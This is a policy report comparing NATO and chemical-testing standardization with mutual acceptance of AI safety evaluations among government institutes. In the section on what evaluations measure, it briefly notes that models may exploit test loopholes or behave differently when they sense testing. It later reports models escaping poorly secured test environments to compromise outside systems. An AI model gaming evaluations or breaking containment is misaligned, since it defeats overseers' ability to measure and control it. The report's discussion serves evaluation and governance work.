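# Lessons from allied military standardization for shared AI safety evaluations

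## What it means for one country to accept another's test

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI. Ten of them, counting the European Union's AI Office, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Some institutes test new models before developers make them generally available. The same model usually reaches users in many countries, so each government must decide whether its own institute needs to test a model that an ally's institute has already tested.

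A second test takes money and time, and the developer has to provide access. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), developers will not want to tailor access to each institute or go through several rounds of testing that yield the same evidence. In *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, Marta Granados Hernández warns of a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes if every government develops its own standards. But there are good reasons to test twice, because a second institute can catch the first one's mistakes, and a government may have secret information, unavailable to the developer, about threats to its own networks.

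Since 1949, NATO's members have had to decide whether to accept one another's tests of ammunition, fuel and equipment, and no body can compel them to agree. Civilian regulators have faced a similar question with chemicals and aircraft. The successes and failures of both groups are the closest available evidence on how far AI safety institutes could rely on one another.

### Five things a country can accept

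A country can accept a common standard, a common test method, a test result, a certificate, or another government's final decision. A hypothetical example helps distinguish these. A developer is about to release a new model, and country A's institute tests how well the model can break into computer networks. Country B, an ally, wants to know how much of A's work it can use.

A standard is an agreed document that specifies how something must be built, done or measured. Suppose countries A and B have both adopted a standard that requires their institutes to test every new model's cyber abilities, give the model suitable tools, and report the method along with the score. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada agreed to collaborate on "interoperable standards to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices. They made weaker commitments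 on testing, promising regular exchanges about methods and saying they would explore coordinated evaluations.

The standard in the invented case lets each institute choose its test. A's institute builds a copy of a company network and sets 50 break-in tasks in it. B's institute uses short puzzles, each with one planted flaw. Both institutes comply, but B can learn little from a puzzle score about how the model would do on the network, where it has to carry out many steps in sequence.

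A and B now also agree on a test method, with the same 50 tasks, tools and marking program, and ten attempts at each task. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, calls such a method a "procedure". B may still decline to use A's result, because A's staff may have set up the tools badly or tested an earlier version of the model than the one the developer releases. To check, B would need the full record of the test, but A may withhold part of it because the record shows how to break into a network. Canada's institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to give enough information for others to understand and trust a result, which is hard to do in a cyber test. Other fields reduce such doubts through peer assessment, in which experts from the partner countries examine the testing body itself.

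Now suppose B is satisfied. A reports that the model completed 18 of the 50 tasks, and B treats the figure as if its own institute had produced it. A shared method makes this easier but isn't required. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a coalition of American and European consumer groups, distinguishes harmonization, which turns two differing standards or procedures into one, from equivalence, which leaves both in place and treats them as the same, on the theory that they produce the same or similar results. Mutual recognition, the agreement to accept the other side's results or certificates, can rest on either. If B wanted to keep its puzzles and still accept A's network score, it would need evidence that the two tests sort models in roughly the same way.

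A certificate is a statement by an authorized body that a product has met a stated requirement, so a score of 18 out of 50 is a pass or a fail only once someone has set the requirement. Suppose Country A certifies any model that completes fewer than 20 tasks, while Country B sets its limit at ten. This model qualifies for A's certificate, but B has no use for that certificate because 18 is over its own limit, even though it agrees with A about every fact of the test.

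A developer's statement that a government institute tested its model gives much less assurance than a certificate. Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that companies can cite government testing in their model reports without disclosing what the institute found, how they responded, or whether the institute thought the response was adequate.

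Finally, suppose B adopts A's limit and accepts the certificate. B's government must still decide what to do about the model. (ISO/IEC uses "decision" for the conclusion that a product has or has not met a requirement; here it means the government's action afterwards.) Suppose B's hospitals run old software that even a mediocre attacker could get into. B can keep the model out of them for six months, while A allows it everywhere, without breaking anything it agreed to.

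Countries have accepted each other's chemical safety tests for decades. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* describes a system in which member countries must accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its rules of good laboratory practice. Each country can still set its own level of environmental protection. Sharing the data alone saves a lot of money, because testing one new pesticide ingredient for its effects on health and the environment costs a company about €21.5 million. AI safety institutes could similarly avoid much duplicated work, even if their governments never agree on which models are safe enough.

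*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that countries begin with exchanges on method and joint evaluations, then gradually explore mutual recognition of results. This order is sensible because a government needs some experience of how another institute works before it stops producing its own numbers. How much experience it needs depends on what kind of number a model evaluation yields.

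### What a model evaluation measures

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. In the simplest kind, an evaluator gives the model a set of questions, and a program, a person or another AI model marks the answers. The cyber case is more elaborate because the model acts as an agent. It uses software tools, sees what happens and chooses its next step, perhaps for hours. Other evaluations test whether a model's safeguards withstand attack, or measure how much a model helps a person with a task compared with an internet search.

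Inspectors measure an artillery shell's diameter in millimetres, and chemists measure a fuel's flash point in degrees. ISO/IEC notes that test results can be expressed in specified units or by comparison with agreed references, and shells and fuels have both. Two competent laboratories with calibrated instruments should therefore get the same number to within a known error. An AI model's ability to break into networks has no unit, and institutes have no common reference model for checking their equipment. The model's score is a count of its successes on a particular set of tasks under particular conditions.

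A test's result can depend heavily on those conditions. Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that evaluators who skip this step risk badly misjudging a model, usually because it has abilities that it does not display under default settings. Even the number of attempts can give the same model very different scores, each of them correct. A model that solves a certain kind of task one time in ten scores about 10 per cent with a single attempt per task. If the evaluator allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any one of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − (1 − 0.1)^10, or about 65 per cent.

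Elicitation also requires a different approach from physical testing. Fuel tests give comparable results when testers follow exactly the same procedure every time. For models, the Network recommends identical marking but is more flexible about prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly and so reveal little about what the second could do. An institute that wants to know the most a model can do may have to treat each model differently, so two institutes that both do this well will not have followed the same steps.

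Other sources of variation lie outside the evaluator's control. Companies that host the same model may compress it or limit how much text it can take in, with materially different results. Answers vary between runs even when the evaluator sets the model's deliberate randomness to zero. Some models exploit loopholes in the test, for instance by looking up the answers online. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested, a problem that does not arise when testing artillery shells. Evaluators can look for signs of this in what the model writes, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

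The score also has statistical error. If A's 50 tasks are a random sample of the tasks it could have set, a score of 18 has a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly seven tasks either way. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 25, which includes A's limit of 20. A second institute with 50 new tasks of the same kind might well have refused the certificate.

A country needs more trust in another's testing to accept a low score than a high one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. If A's institute reports that a model broke into the network, B can take the warning seriously even if it thinks little of A's methods, but if the institute reports that the model failed, B has to ask how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed.

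### The institutes and their powers

Most AI safety institutes test models by voluntary arrangement with developers and do not license models. Britain's, the oldest, dates from November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research directorate inside a government department. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share new models with it for pre-release testing under agreements, but it cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, observe that its access depends on the developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In the autumn of 2026 the institute lost that access for 17 days, after the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from it until US agencies had reviewed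 them.

When access is voluntary, an institute that criticises a developer too forcefully may put its future access at risk, as Wählisch notes. He does not show that any institute has softened a report for this reason. Still, a foreign government that reads a mild report cannot easily tell whether the model is safe or the institute held back criticism to protect its access.

AI evaluation bodies have different mandates, and those mandates can change. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. CAISI writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards, while the European Union's AI Office has regulatory powers. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and its purpose is already disputed. The industry association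 Bitkom wants it to concentrate on the threats that the most advanced models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence favour a remit that extends to privacy, employment, healthcare and law enforcement. An institute with the remit Bitkom wants might test cyber risks very well but have no results for a partner that needs to know whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

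### The Network

The institutes began to cooperate formally in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, when they launched a network then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American institute, now CAISI, led its founding. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union (through the European Commission), France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

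The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) set four aims. Members would advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. They would work towards common best practices for testing, which might include joint tests and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". They would offer guidance, for example through shared approaches to interpreting tests, and would include countries in all regions and at all levels of development by sharing information and technical tools. In the invented case, these aims would cover common methods and some exchange of results. No member committed to treating another's result as equivalent to its own, and the text does not mention certificates.

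In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, sometimes shortened to NAAIMES. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported the change as part of a wider retreat from the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented it as a new focus on the science of measurement and evaluation, with Britain as the Network's coordinator. According to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, the United States takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

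The narrower focus has produced agreement on method. By the time the members met again in Seoul in July 2026, they had finished their first guidance document, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) named AI agents as the next priority. The document explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results, which the founders had given as their example of guidance in 2024.

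Membership had not grown by then, although Brazil, China, India and Israel also have institutes. The ten members also have unequal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each of the Network's joint tests also ran the models, while no document shows Kenya's institute running one. This does not prove that Kenya's institute could not, but a member without the computing power or model access to repeat a test has little choice but to rely on others, and few ways to find out when it should not.

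NATO is a useful comparison because its members are also sovereign states that agree voluntarily. Each may accept a NATO standard in whole or in part, and may declare exceptions. The comparison is weak in two respects. First, NATO's members have a reason to agree because they prepare to fight a common enemy side by side, and the institutes lack that reason. Second, a shell can stay in service for decades, while a developer may replace an AI model within months.

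## Three views of how far AI safety institutes can rely on one another

Governments, researchers and developers mostly want AI safety institutes to work together, but they disagree about how much the institutes should rely on one another. Some think institutes can come to accept one another's results without any authority above them. Others want institutes to share methods while each government decides for itself what a model can do and whether that is too dangerous. A third group considers voluntary cooperation too weak and wants an international body with legal powers. Many people and governments combine these views, and some of the most detailed proposals start with one arrangement and end with another.

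### Accepting results without a central authority

If country B can rely on country A's institute, one good test serves both countries, and B's staff can test something A has not. Haydn Belfield suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that one institute could concentrate on how models work internally while another studied how much they help people with biology. That could be more efficient than each institute doing a little of everything.

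Several governments and a group of AI companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, with common technical standards, tools and methods. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format to ensure comparability" and create a public repository, which could hold testing tools, results, and protocols for attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The signatories recognise that the Network can help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions".

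The Dutch copy of the declaration, dated 10 November, lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. A list published a day earlier in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lacked Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration remains open to others. Both lists include the companies Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, and the Canadian one adds Sakana AI. The US government did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom are on the Dutch list.

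If country A's institute reported that a model completed 18 of 50 break-in tasks, country B could look up that report under the declaration and compare it with its own, but B would not have promised to do anything more with it. The signatories promised to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each country still decides which standards count. A national authority could recognise an ally's standard, but the declaration does not require it to.

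The exemption for sensitive findings could leave the repository with the least information about the dangers that most concern the signatories. The declaration gives particular attention to the misuse of AI for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and institutes are least free to publish their findings in those fields. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that gives outside testers little access today could argue that it is meeting its commitment.

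Two close allies can share more with each other than nine states can, and more than either could put on a public website. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an AI safety partnership that dates from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office, it covers interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, and the two governments will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They will also look for areas where common international standards are most needed and explore staff exchanges. Someone who has spent six months at the other country's institute knows how carefully it sets up its tools, which is hard to learn from a report.

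The recognition in this partnership covers what companies do to keep AI secure, and neither government has said it will accept the other's test results. Interoperable standards would make accepting them easier. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as "intentional overlap and consistency between rules", which lets countries keep separate rules as long as those rules work together. Its plan for governments places systems for building trust and verifying claims in the third and fourth years, and integration across borders in the fourth and fifth. If Britain and Canada followed that timetable from October 2026, they would begin integrating their systems in late 2029.

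Britain also wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed in Paris. G20 members would still have to agree on whose checks to accept.

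*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way for countries to rely on one another without examining each other's models. A group of states would agree on minimum standards and create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions (states and their systems of regulation). Its auditors would check whether a state had written the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. The state's own regulator would license large data centres, AI companies and the most powerful models, and in most countries only that regulator would deal with the companies directly. In the invented case, B would let in models from A because auditors had found A's regulator sound, and B would not need to see the score of 18.

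The organization would have no power to punish anyone. Participating states would pass their own laws against importing products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues borrowed the idea partly from civil aviation, where a UN agency audits each country's oversight of its airlines and the American regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. They argue that states could do this without a treaty, because access to markets gives countries an incentive to comply.

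This proposal only half fits the idea of acceptance without a central authority, because it needs a central certifier. Trager and colleagues give a good reason for having one. Even if every state had its own regulator, it would still be unclear whether the rules matched and whether states were enforcing them. Neither the Paris signatories nor Britain and Canada have appointed an auditor to check. But if a few large markets left the certification scheme, the rest could follow, and the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power.

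### Sharing methods and keeping verdicts national

A government that relies on a foreign test is still accountable to its own parliament and voters for that decision. Suppose country A's institute finds that a model is poor at breaking into networks, country B accepts the finding, and a criminal then uses the model to shut down B's hospitals. B's parliament can question its own ministers and the head of its institute, but it cannot summon A's testers, and B's voters cannot remove A's government. Officials in B therefore have a strong reason to want their own evidence before they tell the public that a model is safe, however much they respect A's staff.

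The case is strongest in national security. B may know of a weakness in its power grid that it would not describe even to a close ally, and a test built around that weakness has to stay in B. A's institute also cannot decide for B how much risk is tolerable, because the people who would suffer from a mistake live in B.

American policy towards the Network fits this view. In a statement NIST published in February 2026, CAISI said the Network focuses on strengthening the science behind AI evaluation. CAISI said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, and for international approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". It added that the members' preliminary consensus on automated tests reflected many of its own efforts, including a draft best-practice guide it had recently released for public comment.

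The United States can gain much from this kind of cooperation without accepting anyone else's results. If other countries test models much as CAISI does, American developers face fewer unfamiliar demands, and CAISI can understand foreign reports more easily. The statement does not mention relying on other members' results. This omission is weaker evidence than a refusal would be, because CAISI was announcing a document about methods.

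A week after the Paris meeting, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reported on a declaration that the United States did sign, which is meant to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Six members of the Network signed this declaration and four signed the Paris text, but only Britain and Japan signed both. Governments that signed only the San Francisco text seem readier to cooperate on protecting technology than on opening it to common evaluation, though signing it did not amount to adopting a policy on foreign test results.

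Like the United States, the European Union prefers its own rules. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October 2026 that the bloc's AI Act was enough to address the risks from rogue AI systems, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Even the Paris signatories, who went further towards common evaluation, left oversight to national authorities.

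The Network needs little change to support national verdicts. Members would keep writing guidance together, comparing tools and running joint exercises, and the Network's guidance already leaves each member to interpret the results. In the hypothetical case, B would take A's 50 tasks and marking program, run the test itself and apply its own limit of ten. B could treat a high score from A as a warning, but it would still have to run the test if A reported a low score.

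Testing twice also gives some protection against mistakes, though sharing methods reduces it. If two institutes each have a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is one in 25 (0.2 × 0.2). But if B uses A's tasks, tools and settings, it will probably miss much of what A missed. If the two always failed together, the chance would stay at one in five and the second test would add no protection. A government that wants an independent second opinion should therefore agree with its allies on how to mark and report a test, but set at least some of the tasks itself.

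Under this approach, if all ten members of the Network wanted to test a new model, its developer would have to arrange access ten times. Governments can also use repeat testing to keep foreign products out. Trager and colleagues mention that the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, forbids countries in its certification systems from duplicating tests, so that none can make the process more onerous or political. AI safety institutes have no such rule, so a government could protect a local developer by taking a long time to test its rivals' models.

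Some institutes lack the computing power or access needed to repeat a test. If their governments want to reach their own verdict, they have to decide whose report to believe.

Leading developers have made proposals that fit this view and could also help make mutual acceptance possible. At a high-level UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced models (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Each state could still do its own assessment under either proposal. Both companies later signed the Paris Declaration.

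### A body with legal powers

Those who want a stronger international body doubt that companies and governments will keep their promises once they can gain by breaking them. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for an international body to oversee advanced AI systems capable of cyber attacks. The body would set standards for containment, which means preventing a model from reaching outside computers during development or testing. It would also keep a register of serious security incidents, which the scientists said should eventually be public. The letter followed a series of incidents in which, Reuters reported, some models got past poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems.

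The scientists argued that voluntary commitments by industry were not enough. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed an accord with the White House that had no formal enforcement mechanism. The scientists' argument applies only partly to the Network. The institutes' promises to one another also lack an enforcement mechanism, but an institute does not lose sales by keeping them. The letter also affects the institutes because the scientists called on organisations that test cyber-capable models, as well as those that develop them, to adopt strict containment standards immediately.

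Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. If he is right, better-secured test environments might be enough. But a body that sets containment standards could also help with engineering failures, so his objection counts more against the wider fears behind the letter than against its main proposal.

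The Paris Declaration drew similar criticism. The French group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. Nichols (2026) wrote in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how effective they could be without the United States and China.

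Belfield's September 2024 proposal describes in detail what could replace such declarations. He models an International AI Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which develops safeguards for nuclear material, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The new agency would likewise develop standards for the most advanced AI models, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and promote research and access to the benefits. It would monitor companies and data centres directly, whereas the organization that Trager and colleagues want would certify a country's regulator, though Belfield calls the difference a spectrum.

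His main argument for monitoring concerns free-riding. A country that regulates strictly bears the burden of doing so, while a lax neighbour can attract developers with cheap computing power and little scrutiny, much as a tax haven attracts money. The strict country then faces both competition from its neighbour and the risks of its neighbour's unsafe models. Institutes that only exchange results can do little about this, because the lax country can refuse to take part or submit flattering reports.

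Belfield would enforce the agency's rules through a second agreement, under which states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not comply. He considers this practical because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on a single company, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear goods under comparable controls. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so stockpiling them would not protect a country for long.

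Belfield's plan has five stages, and the Network's institutes do most of the work in the first two. They first test a new generation of models, then build systems for sharing information and testing together. If they agree on the best steps for a particular kind of evaluation and their governments put those steps into domestic rules, the result is already a standard. Belfield writes that this work "can lay the foundations for shared IAIA safeguards and monitoring" (IAIA is the agency's abbreviation). Governments would then agree on safeguards at international summits and begin remote monitoring. Inspections of data centres come last. The IAEA did not agree its model for inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

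Belfield answers three objections to the nuclear comparison. The first is that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons but do not agree on how dangerous AI is. He replies that evaluations will supply the missing evidence. This is reasonable, but it means that governments need to believe one another's evaluations before the proposed agency exists. The second objection is that software is intangible and hard to inspect. He replies that training a leading model takes enormous data centres and amounts of electricity, which are easy to see. The third is that the IAEA has been a failure. He replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for breaches.

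Developers now replace models within months, which weakens Belfield's assumption that monitoring would be a light burden because a new generation of models would arrive only every one to two years. An agency that took a year to examine each model would always be reporting on models its members had stopped using.

Supporters of a central body also disagree about who should belong to it. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, partly because of concerns about Chinese espionage. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a global framework centred on the United Nations, and criticises countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls. Belfield relies on those controls to make states comply. A body that included China would cover far more of the world's AI development, but it would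 probably have to enforce its rules without them.

Some people support more than one arrangement. Bengio signed the letter asking for an international body, and LawZero, his AI safety organisation, backed the voluntary Paris Declaration less than a month later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the researchers who proposed certifying jurisdictions in 2023, co-led the work on the UN-centred framework. A person can want a strong institution and still accept a weak one in the meantime, but the risk is that governments treat the weak one as sufficient.

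### Where the three views part

Much of this disagreement comes from five practical questions. One is whether states carry out the voluntary agreements they sign. The Paris signatories promised to publish findings in a standard format, but set no deadline and named nobody to check. People who favour mutual acceptance have to believe that institutes will do this anyway because it is useful to them. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to have their intended economic and social effects. That finding supports those who want penalties, although a treaty is more formal than a technical agreement between institutes that already work together.

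Domestic industrial interests can also undermine voluntary agreements. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, which Nichols calls a "Canadian champion", and both companies signed the Paris Declaration alongside their governments. If Canada's institute found a serious danger in a Cohere model, it would have to publish a finding that could drive away a favoured company's foreign customers, and its partners would need to trust it to do so. A government that makes the final judgment itself is less exposed to a partner's bias, but it can be biased in favour of its own companies too. An international agency would be more independent of any one company, though its member governments would bring the same interests to its board.

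The views also differ on what would make a state rely on foreign inspectors. The British and Canadian plans depend on familiarity, built through regular exchanges between experts and perhaps exchanges of staff. Certification of jurisdictions would add outside auditors and the threat of losing a market. Supporters of an agency put more weight on independence. Hans Blix, when he headed the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift company and remarked that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might not be as credible. An AI safety institute that tests its own country's models is in a position somewhat like the owner's. Those who prefer national verdicts would answer that a government needs its own inspector even if others have already tested a model.

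All of this assumes that AI evaluations are repeatable and stay valid long enough to be useful. If two competent institutes test the same model by the same method and get very different scores, neither has much reason to accept the other's. The same problem would affect an international agency's tests and a country's own verdicts. Rules can also become outdated quickly. In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested licensing models whose training took more than 10^24 computing operations. A year later Belfield described 10^26, a hundred times higher, as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

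All three views depend on whether the state that hosts the developers will let others test their models. Trager and colleagues expected leading companies and their home states to resist monitoring that might reveal technical secrets, which is partly why they gave the work to national regulators. A government cannot form its own verdict on a model that its institute cannot examine, mutual acceptance is of little use if the host country withholds the results, and an agency would need the host's consent to inspect. Belfield's threat to withhold chips would work against countries that import them, but the United States hosts many of the leading developers and part of the chip supply chain. Refusing to import American AI products would put more pressure on Washington, but countries that did so would lose some of the best models. Even a close ally can lose early access to American models at the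 White House's request, as Britain did in the autumn of 2026.

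## How NATO members agree on standards and whether they carry them out

The governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised to publish their findings in a standard format, and nobody knows yet whether they will. NATO's members have made voluntary promises about common standards for 75 years, so their record gives some idea of what to expect.

NATO members recognised early in the Cold War that forces fighting side by side would have to share ammunition, fuel, spare parts, intelligence and radio frequencies, according to *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025). They set up the Military Agency for Standardization in 1951. Its work has since passed to several other bodies, including the present NATO Standardization Office (NATO, *Standardization*, 2022). Progress was slow, and *Standardization in NATO*, a 1978 report by GAO, the audit office of the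 US Congress, found that the lack of common standards had made existing forces more expensive to maintain and less effective in combat.

*NATO Standardization Documents Development Process* (Cristofari and Schmaglowski, 2018) reports that NATO had 1,203 standards in force in May 2018. Just over half covered equipment and supplies, and nearly all the rest covered operations, such as doctrine and procedures. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* describes the system as "basically voluntary", although members can agree to make particular standards mandatory.

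### From a proposal to a draft

The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (AAP-03, 2022) divides the life of a standard into seven phases. One such standard, STANAG 3105, covers the connections ground crews use to pump fuel under pressure into an aircraft or draw it out. Suppose it did not exist and one member's air force wanted it.

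In the first phase, somebody identifies a requirement. Heads of government or NATO's defence planners can set one, and the members cannot reject it because they have already endorsed it. A requirement for a refuelling connection would more likely start with a proposal, which any interested party may send to the relevant tasking authority, a senior NATO committee that can assign work to groups of experts. The proposal has to explain the need, a possible solution, the urgency, and the effect on interoperability, the members' ability to operate together.

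In the second phase, validation, the committee's staff ask every member whether the need is real and whether members are willing and able to do the work. One air force might reply that a cheap adapter would solve the problem without a standard. If the members do not confirm both points, the committee can drop the proposal. Otherwise it names a working group to write the standard and a custodian to lead the drafting.

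In the third phase, drafting, the group has to look first for a suitable standard from outside NATO, then for a NATO standard that it could modify, then for a civilian standards body that would write one with NATO. It writes a new NATO standard only if all three searches fail. If the experts cannot agree on a text by the deadline, the committee can approve the latest draft anyway, send it back with guidance, or abandon the task.

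The group produces two documents. The standard contains the technical content, such as the dimensions of the connection. The STANAG is a short covering document in which members agree to implement the standard. It lists the actions that count as doing so. For equipment, these may include changing national specifications, altering purchasing programmes or taking part in trials. AI safety institutes would need a similar list, because if they agreed only to give every model "suitable tools" in a cyber test, nobody could tell whether an institute had complied.

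### Six ways to reply

In the fourth phase, each member decides whether to ratify the standard. Myriounis (2018), in *Monitoring STANAG Implementation*, describes how the Greek defence staff decide. They first ask whether the standard concerns something Greek forces do. If it does not, Greece replies that it is not participating. If it does, they check whether the standard meets a genuine interoperability requirement, then work through the consequences for training, equipment, budgets and law. If they can solve only some of the resulting problems, Greece ratifies with reservations. If they cannot forecast when Greece will implement the standard, it promises future implementation without giving a date.

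The Czech Republic publishes its replies. *Oznámení č. 9/2026* (Úř OSK SOJ, 2026), a notice from the country's defence standardization office, lists 15 for June 2026. The table shows the six replies that AAP-03 allows and how often the Czechs gave each.

| Reply | What the member promises | Counts towards issuing the standard? | Czech replies, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | Full implementation, with a date | Yes | 10 |
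| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | Implementation except for stated parts, with a date | Yes | 1 |
| Ratifying, future implementation | Full implementation, no date | Yes | 3 |
| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | Implementation except for stated parts, no date | Yes | 0 |
| Not ratifying | Nothing | No | 0 |
| Not participating | Nothing | No | 1 |

A country that replies "ratifying and implementing" is promising to carry out a standard by a given date, which can be years away. The reply doesn't mean that work has begun. The Czech Republic gave it for training requirements for medical staff, which it expects to put into practice in July 2028, and for a framework for using biometrics, with a target of 36 months after NATO issues the standard.

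The three promises without a date all concerned communications or data: an interface for downloading reconnaissance data, the control of satellite terminals, and a numbering plan for military telephones. The one refusal to participate concerned internet-protocol networks. Most of the ten firm promises were about doctrine, medicine or procedures. One country's replies in one month cannot establish a pattern, but the difference makes sense because rewriting a manual costs a ministry much less than replacing a communications network. Myriounis puts the cost of interoperability at up to 40 per cent of the budget for buying and maintaining a military system.

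A member uses a reservation to state which parts of a standard it will not implement, or will not implement in full. The Czech reservation concerned the minimum range of tests that laboratories in military field hospitals must be able to perform. The public notice does not give the reservation's content. A country might, for example, accept every test on the list except one blood test for which it has no portable equipment. Its allies would then know to send patients who need that test elsewhere. Members can also attach comments, but may not use them to limit what they have promised.

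AI safety institutes could use reservations in the same way. An institute might accept a common cyber test but declare that it can run only one attempt at each task when the method calls for ten. Its partners would then know that its scores were likely to be too low, which is more useful than the institute rejecting the test or accepting it without disclosing the limit.

### How many members must agree

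The committee sets the criteria for bringing each STANAG into force separately, rather than requiring a fixed number of ratifications. It considers which members have the capability in question, which contribute most to it, and how urgent the need is. Cristofari and Schmaglowski advise that a simple majority is probably the wrong default for most standards. If 17 of NATO's 32 members ratified a standard for air-to-air refuelling but the few that own most of the tanker aircraft did not, very little would change despite the majority. Fewer ratifications would achieve more if they included the countries with most of the tankers.

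When the replies meet the criteria, the Standardization Office asks all members for permission to promulgate (formally issue) the standard. This fifth phase uses a silence procedure, so the request succeeds if no member objects within ten working days. Any member can also object earlier, during ratification, and a single objection sends the documents back to the committee. A reply of "not ratifying" doesn't send them back unless the member also objects.

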